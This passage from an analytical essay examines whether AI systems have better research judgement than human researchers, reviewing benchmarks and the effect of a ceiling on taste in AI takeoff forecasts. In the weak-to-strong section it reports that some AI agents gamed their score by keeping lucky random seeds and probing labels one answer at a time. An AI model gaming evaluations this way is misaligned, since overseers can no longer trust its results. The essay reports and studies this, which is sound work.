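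At least one editor may have been much better than the panel. Each editor rated eight pitches, and one got all eight right. Someone with the editors' average accuracy would do that about once in 3,400 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain it, even with 48 people trying. This editor may have been an exceptional judge or may have recognised some of the articles. Eight pitches are too few to show whether the model could beat this editor.

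The leading models' 31 per cent also understates how well they judge ideas. Six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier, and one put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the better tier, GPT-5.2 was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The models without fine-tuning could often identify the better pitch, but they misjudged the boundaries between journal tiers.

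A model trained on editors' decisions can beat editors because each decision reflects both standards the whole field shares and the quirks of the editor who made it, and the quirks mostly cancel out over many decisions. If an editor's rating is the shared standard plus a personal error with three times the standard's variance, one editor's rating has a correlation of 0.5 with the standard, the average of three editors' ratings 0.71, and the average of a hundred 0.99. The model is trained on thousands of decisions about different pitches rather than a hundred ratings of the same one, but it still learns mainly the shared standard.

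The model also had thousands of practice questions with answers, while the editors had only a description of the four tiers, so some of its lead may come from learning how this test sorts pitches. Its knowledge goes out of date, too. A larger model scored 46.7 per cent when trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 and 58.3 per cent when trained on recent ones. The version trained on older articles put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier because journals had become more selective.

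Publication is an imperfect measure of an idea's worth. Gong and colleagues point out that a good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done, and a modest idea can reach a top journal because the study was done and written up very well. Reviewers' tastes also matter. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore score less than 100 per cent, though nobody knows how much less. The limit probably varies by field, which may be one reason the best model scored 85.5 per cent in psychology but only 55 per cent in public administration.

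Journals may also prefer safe work to original work, and a model trained on their decisions will learn that preference. If every leading journal rejects a brilliant idea, the test counts a low rating as correct. The preference-scored test by Baig and colleagues has a similar problem.

Citations depend on a much larger group of people than a journal's editors and reviewers. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) ranked 38 papers from early 2024 that proposed ways to improve language models through reinforcement learning, based on how quickly other papers cited them over the next 15 months. AI models compared the papers in pairs, using a short summary of each paper's main idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, and longer summaries barely helped.

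When Gemini could read the papers' full introductions and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking. Mahajan and colleagues treated this as a rough minimum for superhuman taste. The models scored lower with only the summaries, so the researchers concluded that models in 2025 lacked superhuman taste.

They were more cautious about calling the models worse than people, because no people had taken the test. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the test left out most of the weak work. Human reviewers also struggle to rank papers that are all fairly good. Citation speed depends partly on fashion and on how well known the authors are, which a summary of the idea doesn't reveal. A low score could therefore reflect poor judgement, too little information or a poor measure of success.

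### How much of the remaining error is avoidable?

Trained models have beaten typical experts and small panels on some of these tests, but none shows that AI has passed the best human judge. The tests also don't show how much better predictions could get, because some of the AI systems' mistakes may be unavoidable. Three studies from October 2026 provide some evidence on this, though none includes human predictions.

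Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small machine learning tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. Five models then predicted the effect of each change before seeing the result. On the 269 usable cases, the predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correlated at 0.70 with the results. It was right 82 per cent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt.

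With a correlation of 0.70, perfect foresight could increase the gain from choosing from a fixed list by at most 43 per cent. But Bansal and colleagues deliberately asked for equal numbers of harmful and helpful changes. Telling these apart is probably easier than ranking serious proposals, so there could be more room for improvement in real research. The team ran each experiment only once and doesn't know how well a perfect predictor would have done.

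More experience could remove some of the error. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 2,653 experiments on nine AI systems and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the improvement from further changes to five of them. The average correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when it could read the records of earlier experiments on the same system.

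Thinking for longer helped much less than having the records. On one of the systems, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records increased it to 0.89, even at the lowest setting. Across 13 models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them. These results fit Oliver Sourbut's view that research taste comes mainly from experience.

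Better predictions had a smaller effect on the research itself. Wang and colleagues let the model choose 24 experiments over several rounds, and the best improvement it found was 15.8 per cent larger on average when it started with the records. A big gain in judgement can therefore improve research only modestly, at least when the model chooses from similar sets of ideas and has time to learn from its own results.

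Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of the error that no judge could avoid. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Then they repeated 24 of them nine times each, changing only the random settings used in training, to see how much the scores varied by chance.

They measured errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score will match the previous one gives an average error of 0.61. Someone who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of about 0.21, because individual scores vary by chance. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at roughly 0.41. If the trend continues, the models will have closed 90 per cent of the gap by October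 2030.

The real limit is probably higher than 0.21, so the models may be closer to it than these figures suggest. The estimate leaves out variation in how the AI "Coder" carries out the same instructions, and no judge could know every experiment's true average in advance. We don't know how much of the remaining gap a better judge could close.

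## Can AI choose proposals and next experiments better than researchers do?

Besides predicting which of two finished ideas worked better, research judgement includes assessing untried proposals, coming up with new ones, and deciding what to do next when a project is going badly. In tests of these other skills, AI systems' results have ranged from beating the best of several experts to scoring little better than chance.

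### Wrong turns in real projects

Anthropic's test used 129 detours from sessions held between January and March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each detour, a model that had seen only the earlier work proposed a next step, and a Claude judge that knew how the session had ended compared that step with the researcher's.

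Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Because there were only 129 moments, Mythos Preview's true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 72 per cent.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher could have done better, so the models were compared with researchers' mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* makes the same point, and adds that nobody has independently audited the company's figures. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

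The two results together give a rough idea of how a model would do over a whole project. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64 per cent of the time after a detour and 20 per cent after a good move, and a share *d* of all decisions are detours. It would win half of all comparisons when:

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) = 0.5, so *d* ≈ 0.68

About two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours. If only one in five were detours, Mythos Preview would win about 29 per cent of the time.

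That may be too harsh on the model. When a researcher has made a strong move, a model can match it without improving on it. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody ever tried the model's. This hindsight probably exaggerates the AI's lead after detours, when the judge knows the human plan failed, and its deficit after good moves, when the judge knows the human plan worked. Some of the detours may also have been sensible choices that happened to fail.

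The "practical ceiling" on Anthropic's chart is the closest anyone has come to measuring how much research judgement could still improve. Most tests compare AI with people, so they can't show how far either is from the limit. Anthropic's ceiling is the score of an "ideal" answer that a model wrote with hindsight, so the gap between that score and Mythos Preview's is roughly what better judgement could still add. No answer can win more than 100 per cent of the time, so the gap is at most 36 percentage points.

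The gap can overstate the room for improvement, because hindsight includes things nobody could have known at the time. Suppose a crash has three equally likely causes. A model that has read the ending names the right one every time, but even a perfect judge without hindsight could only choose the quickest way to find out. The gap can also understate the room for improvement, because the model with hindsight sees only the route the session took and may miss a shortcut that nobody tried. A more capable model might also write a better "ideal" answer from the same information.

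A win rate also doesn't measure how much time a better step would save. A suggestion that saves ten minutes and one that saves a week each count as one win. Forecasters therefore couldn't use even an exact figure for the gap to work out how many experiments perfect judgement could save.

### Agreeing with experienced researchers

Baig and colleagues tested AI systems on proposals instead of next steps. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. After discussion and filtering, 92 pairs remained in which one researcher clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference about 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs usually gives a score between 40 and 60 per cent, and nearly all the other models were in that range.

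Some of Fable 5's deficit seems to come from misunderstanding the task. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal to answer a question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right, far worse than guessing. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, so later models may close the gap.

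But this test can't reveal judgement better than the researchers' own. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently has a chance *q* of picking it. Two researchers agree if they are both right or both wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77, so *q* ≈ 0.87

A perfect judge would then agree with the answer key only 87 per cent of the time, because the key would be wrong for 13 per cent of pairs. A worse judge who had learned the researchers' habits could score higher.

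Shared mistakes make the problem worse. If a fashionable but mistaken belief reversed the researchers' usual accuracy on a fifth of the pairs, each would pick the better proposal in only 13 per cent of those pairs. The researchers would still agree with each other 77 per cent of the time, but the perfect judge's agreement with them would fall to 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.13), making the judge look slightly worse than an ordinary researcher. Somebody would have to carry out the proposals to find out who was right.

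### Ranking their own ideas

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) did have the proposals carried out. Six AI models read seven language-research papers that were only weeks old, so there was little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each result would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Another AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

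The judges rated 194 of the models' experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The models were worse at identifying their best ideas. The experiment a model ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But taking the first experiment the model wrote down worked about as well. The model's ranking did 3 percentage points better, with an uncertainty range from 8 points worse to 15 points better.

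Designing an experiment didn't help a model predict its result either. The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better, and the average forecast of all six models did slightly better, at 0.179. A forecast based only on how often experiments had passed scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five plans did about as well as the one that had designed the experiment. This fits Oliver Sourbut's view that taste comes from seeing results, since the model that designed the experiments had searched the literature but had still seen none of their results.

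No people took part, so Kanke's results can't show whether researchers would have ranked the experiments better. The models also had information that every experiment would run regardless of its rank, and they might have reasoned more carefully if the ranking had decided how to spend a budget. The auditors were AI models that had seen the results, so they may have judged an experiment's value differently than a researcher would.

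*IdeaTaste* had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science and scored them by their resemblance to papers published in 2026. Even human papers scored only about 12 out of 100 for sharing ideas with each other. The AI proposals scored about 2, or 18 per cent of the human level. They did a little better at citing the same literature, reaching 26 per cent of the human level.

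A low score could mean that the models had original ideas that researchers had missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. The reviewers gave the papers an average of 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings.

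The reviewers labelled 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-written, so their ratings may reflect prejudice as well as quality. Ideas that become papers have also usually survived some experiments, whereas nobody had tested the AI proposals. We can also learn little about the best ideas from averages. If one proposal in a thousand were brilliant, it could matter more to a field than all the rest, but a sample of 96 would probably not include one.

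*IdeaTaste* is also weak evidence about the strongest AI systems, because most of the models it tested are small or cheap. The models' scores also did not track their apparent quality. Llama 4 Scout, released by Meta in 2025, matched more human ideas than any other model tested but got the lowest ratings from reviewers.

### Running a whole project

AI has done best when it can choose a series of experiments and see a score after each one. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 experts and 20 AI models up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each task. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt set the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a taste multiplier of 2.3, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower figure puts the model ahead. Its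 runs cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

The models still had obvious weaknesses. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was luck. If a model that usually skips such a basic precaution can come close to the experts or beat them, there must be room for improvement.

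None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component wholly new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Most of the experts' solutions, like those of the better AI runs, combined known methods in new ways. The test therefore measures skill at using existing ideas, and shows little about whether AI or experts would be better at inventing new ones.

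Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents more freedom. They wanted to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one that makes many mistakes, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels:

gap recovered = (method's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

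For example, if the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80 with correct labels, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing what they found. They recovered 97 per cent, for about $18,000. The agents almost reached the ceiling on this task, so the people were far below it.

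The comparison favored the agents, though. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They could also invent their own methods, while the people were tuning existing ones. Better researchers with as much time might have come much closer to the agents' result.

The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat, either by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest or by changing one answer at a time to discover the correct labels. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both maths and coding problems, and the other only on maths. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.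 The team suspects that it applied the method badly, but also notes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

People chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different starting direction. Agents without assigned directions settled on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

Wen and colleagues ask whether an AI researcher needs taste or just enough variety. The answer depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run. A researcher whose ideas work one time in four needs 16 tries for a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, and an AI agent whose ideas work one time in 20 needs 90. Each training run on this project took less than two hours, so 90 tries would be practical. But if a laboratory could run only ten, the researcher would have a 94 per cent chance of success and the agent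 40 per cent.

AI companies still leave the biggest choices to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Even on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months needed at least one human intervention.

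OpenAI also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This is weak evidence that they plan badly, because planning takes few words and, as Owen's interviews suggested, little of a human researcher's time. OpenAI may also want people to keep control for reasons unrelated to skill. METR made a more direct assessment during a visit to Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

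### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the comparisons between AI and people.

| What the AI had to do | What decided the result | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a next step after a detour | A model that knew the ending | Best model won 64% |
| Suggest a next step after a good move | A model that knew the ending | Models won about 20% |
| Pick the better of two safety proposals | Researchers' preferences | 60%, against 77% |
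| Write proposals for a research area | Papers published later | 18% of the human level |
| Choose a series of experiments | A score visible throughout | 2.3 times the best expert's taste |
| Solve the weak-to-strong problem | A score visible throughout | 97% of the gap, against 23% |

AI won both contests that had a visible score, but the tests differ in so many ways that this pattern alone doesn't show why. Cases where researchers changed only one feature of a test give better evidence.

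The AI's win rate in Anthropic's test fell from 64 to about 20 per cent when only the selection of moments changed. A company could therefore make its models look better or worse than its staff by choosing which moments to include. Only a random sample of moments would show whether the models or the staff usually choose better.

Hiding exactly how the work will be scored also makes a large difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks this way, Opus 5.0's taste multiplier fell from 1.12, slightly ahead of the best expert, to 0.54, which would put it well behind. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the experts knew how they would be scored and might also have struggled without that information. With only four tasks, the drop could also be chance. But it fits the rest of the evidence, and real research often has no reliable score. For example, someone trying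 to make a model more honest first has to decide how to measure honesty.

The choice of answer key also affects the results. AI lost on the tests marked against researchers' preferences or later papers, where it loses marks for disagreeing with people even when it is right. Those losses are compatible with its win on TasteVal, and are weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

### Testing AI against the very best

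An AI that beats an expert may still be worse than the best researcher alive. TasteVal had an average of three of its 24 experts per task, so the human standard was typically the best of three. The AI Futures forecasters assume that the top researcher in 1,000 has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If so, the best of three has about 1.4 times the median, and the top expert in 1,000 would be about 2.6 times better than the best of three, slightly ahead of Opus 5.5's 2.3. But the assumed spread is largely a guess, and a single attempt reflects luck as well as taste, so it's unclear whether Opus 5.5 has passed the top of the human range even on these tasks.

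To separate skill from luck, a study could give a hundred researchers a set of tasks, then invite the best five back for new ones. Anyone who had merely been lucky would probably do worse the second time. It would also help to give people and AI systems the same research budget and let their rankings decide how to spend it, as Kanke suggests.

For choices within a project, a laboratory could improve on Anthropic's test by picking moments at random and running the AI's suggestion. It would restart each project from the same point, give the AI's plan as much computing time as the researcher's had, and compare the results. It would need about 780 comparisons to distinguish an AI whose plans win 55 per cent of the time from one whose plans win half the time. If each AI plan took ten hours on one chip, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, running them all would cost about $20,000.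 A laboratory could afford this test for small experiments, but not for the largest training runs.

Choosing problems is much harder to test, because it can take years to learn whether a choice was good. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911, then seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The theory is already known, so nobody would have to wait years for a result, and its predictions have held up so well that judging the model's answer wouldn't depend on taste.

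Much would depend on what the researchers told the model. By 1911, Einstein had realised that a person falling freely doesn't feel their own weight, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. If the researchers pointed the model to these clues and asked for a new theory of gravity, they would be making the strategic choice for it. To test strategic taste, they would have to give it all the open problems of 1911 and let it decide which to work on.

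Success would show that an AI could match Einstein, one of the best researchers in history, but not how far it could surpass him. An earlier cut-off date would help with that, because a model that reached the theory from what people knew in 1906, before Einstein's insight about falling, would have had less to work from than he did. Failure would be harder to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from, and the model might simply know too little. The answer could also leak into the training data through a single footnote in a later edition of an old book.

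General relativity is also an unusually favourable case, because Einstein found it mostly by thinking about facts that were already known. Quantum mechanics depended much more on experiments done after 1911, and a model could not have worked out the results of those experiments by judgement alone.

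## What difference does the ceiling make to forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress need an estimate of how far research judgement can rise, though no test has measured this. The estimate hardly matters until AI matches the best human researchers, because a ceiling above that level can't slow progress before then. In the AI 2027 forecast and the model that replaced it, most of the acceleration after that point comes from better judgement.

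### From taste to speed in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the speed of research with a progress multiplier. A company with a multiplier of 25 improves its algorithms as much in one week as its human researchers would in 25 weeks without AI. The table shows their four milestones and their median estimates, assuming the company gets no extra computing power for training.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next one | Forecast time with AI |
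|---|---|---|---|
| AI equal to the best coder | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| AI equal to the best researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| AI far better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| AI far better than the best human at every mental task | 2,000 | | |

Little of the multiplier of 25 comes from judgement. An AI system at this milestone works 30 times as fast as a person, and the company runs 30 copies for every researcher it used to have. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the extra speed makes research only 7 times faster, because each researcher now has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. The extra copies contribute a factor of 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best contributes a factor of 2.5. The three factors multiply to about 52, which Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly halve to 25 because copies of one system share blind spots. An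 estimate based on a survey of five people from AI companies came out at 24. Multiplying separate guesses for each way AI could help gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high.

From there to 250, the whole increase comes from taste. The third milestone is defined as two gaps above the best researcher, each equal to the gap between a company's median researcher and its best. In the survey, AI company staff put that gap at a factor of 3.25 for judgement alone, so two gaps give a factor of about 10 (3.25 × 3.25). The last step multiplies the total by 8. The same reasoning would have given about 18, but the estimate was lowered because improvements should get harder to find.

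The 19-year figure in the table also depends on there being no ceiling near the best human performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that humans would need 10 years of research to build an AI equal to the median researcher, and 15 to build one equal to the best. Crossing that gap multiplies the total effort by 1.5. If the next two gaps each do the same, the total rises to 15 × 1.5² ≈ 34 years, or 19 more than the first 15. If the ceiling were just above the best human, no amount of research would cross those two gaps.

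Suppose instead that AI could still reach the last two milestones, but its better taste no longer made research faster. The multiplier would stay at 25, so the 19 years of human work would take nine months and the 95 years would take 3.8 years. With this ceiling on the benefit of taste, the work would take about four and a half years in total, roughly ten times as long as the five and a half months it takes if the multiplier rises as forecast.

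The exact height of a distant ceiling matters much less. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035, but they say the story would go basically the same way if it stopped at 1,000.

### The equations of the AI Futures Model

The group's later model, introduced in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*, describes the feedback between taste and progress with an equation:

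dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

- S is software efficiency. When S doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.
- dS/dt is how fast S rises over time.
- T is the company's average research taste, with the median human researcher set at 1.
- X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets through experiments. It depends on chips and on coding labour.
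- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, T × X ÷ S^β. If taste and throughput stay the same, growth slows as S rises.

But taste doesn't stay the same in the model. It rises with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by S. If the company adds no training compute, and AI does all the research, we can choose units so that T = S^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of S. Then:

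dS/dt = X × S^(1 + m − β)

growth rate = X × S^(m − β)

With fixed throughput, growth speeds up only if m is greater than β. If the two are equal, software improves at a steady percentage rate, and if m is smaller, growth slows. The forecasters call the accelerating case a taste-only singularity.

With Lifland's median parameters, growth slows a little. The forecasters say that if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20 per cent longer than the last. They calculate this as 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), which follows from the equation when β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each doubling of S improves taste by 19 per cent but makes further improvements 24 per cent harder. Taste needs about four doublings of S to double once, and over those four doublings the gap compounds to about 20 per cent.

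These parameters are very uncertain. In 38 per cent of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, taste alone was enough for growth to accelerate. In 17 per cent, the acceleration was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast. The company can also speed up progress by buying chips and automating more coding. Half the simulations went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within about five years.

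The full model also puts a ceiling on taste, so taste rises more slowly than under the formula T = S^m and eventually levels off. The forecasters left the ceiling out when they calculated the 38 per cent, so that figure is the chance that acceleration starts. A low enough ceiling could stop it soon afterwards.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar test. In its model, progress accelerates only if a number called r is greater than 1, and growth slows as software approaches its limits. The ratio of m to β plays a similar role in the taste-only calculation, and is about 0.8 at Lifland's medians. In AI 2027, he and Kokotajlo had used an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has built several models of AI takeoff, had by then lowered his estimate from 2 to 1.2. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the modellers count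 research effort in different ways, but they fall on both sides of 1.

### If taste stops at the best human

Even if no AI can have better taste than the best human researcher, an AI company could still gain a lot by bringing all its research up to that level. In the model, the best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The average researcher has about 1.09 times the median, because the best people pull the average up. Replacing all the researchers with AIs that match the best one would therefore make research about 3.4 times as fast (3.7 ÷ 1.09).

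The company could do this only once. From then on, T stays at 3.7 while improvements keep getting harder to find. With Lifland's β, each doubling of software efficiency takes 24 per cent longer than the one before. By the time software is about 48 times as efficient, the company is back to the pace it had before it replaced its researchers.

More experiments could make up for this, but to keep the same pace, the company would have to raise its experiment throughput by 24 per cent with every doubling of S. If it has all the coding labour it could use, throughput in the model grows in proportion to experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65, so each doubling would require about 40 per cent more compute. Progress could continue this way for years, but only as fast as the company could get chips.

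The gain of 3.4 times may be too high. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, pointed out in a comment on the model that the best people in a laboratory set directions for everyone else, so they count for more than a simple average implies. If half of a company's choices already come from people with a taste of 3.7, and the rest come from typical researchers, its average is about 2.4. Raising every choice to 3.7 would then give a gain of only 1.5 times. One of the modellers replied that they had meant to use something other than a simple average but hadn't got to it in time.

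### A ceiling further up

The table uses the same equations to show how much it matters whether the ceiling is at the best human, a few times higher or 1,000 times higher. It assumes that software efficiency is doubling every three months when AI matches the best human's taste, and that the company gets no more chips or coding labour afterwards. It uses Lifland's median values of m and β, and taste follows the formula until it reaches the ceiling, then stays there. This is only an illustration, because the full model limits taste more gradually.

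| Ceiling on taste, compared with the best human | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Time until it is a million times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 years | 88 years |
| 3.25 times | 3.5 years | 28 years |
| 10 times | 3.2 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.2 years | 8 years |

For a thousandfold improvement in software, nearly all the difference to the forecast comes from raising the ceiling from the best human's level to 3.25 times that level. Raising it above about 5.5 times makes no difference, because software improves a thousandfold before AI's taste gets that far. Even for a millionfold improvement, AI needs only about 31 times the best human's taste. A forecast of very fast progress therefore requires much less than the claim that AI could be 1,000 times better at choosing experiments.

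On these figures, a ceiling at two or three times the best human's level would still allow a lot of progress in the first few years but would hold it back badly later.

Kwa was also the commenter who questioned whether someone nine SDs above the median researcher would have ideas 50 times better. Nine SDs is close to the model's "superintelligent AI researcher" milestone. In the model, the best researcher is about 3.1 SDs above the median, and the superintelligent AI researcher is twice that distance above the best researcher, at about 9.3 SDs. If every 3.1 SDs multiply taste by 3.7, that AI has 3.7³ ≈ 50 times the median researcher's taste, or about 14 times the best researcher's.

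The modellers reply that taste has limits but the formula works well around the human range. That gives little support for using it at nine SDs. Their survey of twelve people doesn't go beyond the top human, and a formula that works well up to 3.1 SDs could greatly overestimate taste at nine. If ideas at nine SDs were only 12 times better than the median researcher's, AI would be about 3.25 times better than the best human, and the second row of the table would apply.

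Another problem is that the equation treats taste and throughput as interchangeable, so a taste value of 50 counts for as much as running 50 times as many experiments. But even someone with perfect taste has to wait for at least one experiment to finish. In a footnote to the post on the model, Kokotajlo said he wanted to think more about this kind of delay, because the model treats computing power as the bottleneck.

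However, Kwa raised the possibility that a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less computing power, which would raise X as well as T. The forecasters estimated X by asking what would happen if human researchers had more or fewer chips, and people may be much worse than AI at finding ways to do this.

### When computing power or data runs short first

Some researchers think the ceiling on research judgement hardly matters because something else, which they usually take to be computing power, will limit progress first. On this view, bigger training runs matter more than better algorithms, and algorithms improve mainly because companies have more chips to test them on.

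The AI Futures Model incorporates part of this. Coding labour can't fully replace chips in the formula for X, so even unlimited coding would speed up research by only a limited factor. The forecasters' 90 per cent range for that factor is 2 to 201, according to Kwa. This limit doesn't apply to taste, which multiplies the value of every experiment, so a ceiling on taste matters a lot in the model. Going from median taste to the best human's would help a company limited only by chips as much as having about 7.5 times the computing power for experiments.

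Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to the computing argument by citing their survey's estimate that a company of the best researchers would make about six times as much progress as one of median researchers with the same chips. They also note that AI models keep getting better at a fixed cost. This second point is weaker than it looks, because companies found those improvements while their supply of chips for experiments was growing quickly, and the trend doesn't show how many they would have found with a fixed supply.

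Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 once experiments and data are taken into account. If r started above 1, they expected it to fall soon, after less than a tenfold gain in software efficiency. Epoch AI's economic model GATE caps the total gain at 10,000-fold by default, while Davidson's 2023 model caps it at a trillionfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low.

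These limits on software also limit how much taste can improve. With Lifland's m of 0.248 and no extra training compute, a gain of G in software multiplies taste by G^0.248:

| Limit on further software gains | Most that AI's taste could grow |
|---|---|
| 10 times (Erdil and Barnett) | 1.8 times |
| 10,000 times (GATE) | 10 times |
| 10¹² times (Davidson) | 950 times |

If the limit in GATE is right, an AI that starts with the best human's taste can get only about 10 times better through software alone, so it doesn't matter whether the ceiling on taste is 20 times or 1,000 times the best human. The AI would never reach Kwa's nine SDs this way, since that needs a software gain of about 38,000 times. The thousandfold advantage in AI 2027 is possible only with something like Davidson's limit. The actual improvements in taste would be smaller, because the gain in GATE is measured from today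 and AI will use some of it before it matches the best human. Bigger training runs would increase them, since ten times the training compute improves taste as much as ten times the software efficiency.

The software limits are guesses too. Davidson's estimates of r rely mainly on how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an older model's performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses the most important gains, where a new method does things the old one could never have done. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without matching the best programs. If they are right, a limit expressed as a saving in computing power may badly understate how much better AI can get. But they have no way to measure these gains, and their own r of 4 depends on intuition about how large the gains are.

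Data could also run short. The AI Futures Model has no separate term for data and in effect assumes that it improves in step with algorithms. A commenter on the model argued that much recent progress came from sources that companies can't keep expanding, such as paying experts to write out the steps of mathematical proofs. The same commenter cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that, by October 2025, companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By Ord's estimate, another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million.

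Lifland replied that such arguments are useful, but that he gives more weight to extending past trends, which has a better record. He did move his forecasts later to allow for data problems. Research taste may be hard to train because AI learns good judgement from examples of research that worked, and such examples are scarce. That difficulty would lower m long before AI got near any ceiling on the skill.

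### What changed in 2026

Most of the forecasters' revisions in 2026 were to the date when AI would take over research, which the ceiling barely affects. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI was getting better at long coding tasks faster than expected. METR's simpler model puts 99 per cent automation of AI research in late 2032. METR's note also criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on one assumption, which is how much easier or harder each doubling in task length becomes. Changing that assumption could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

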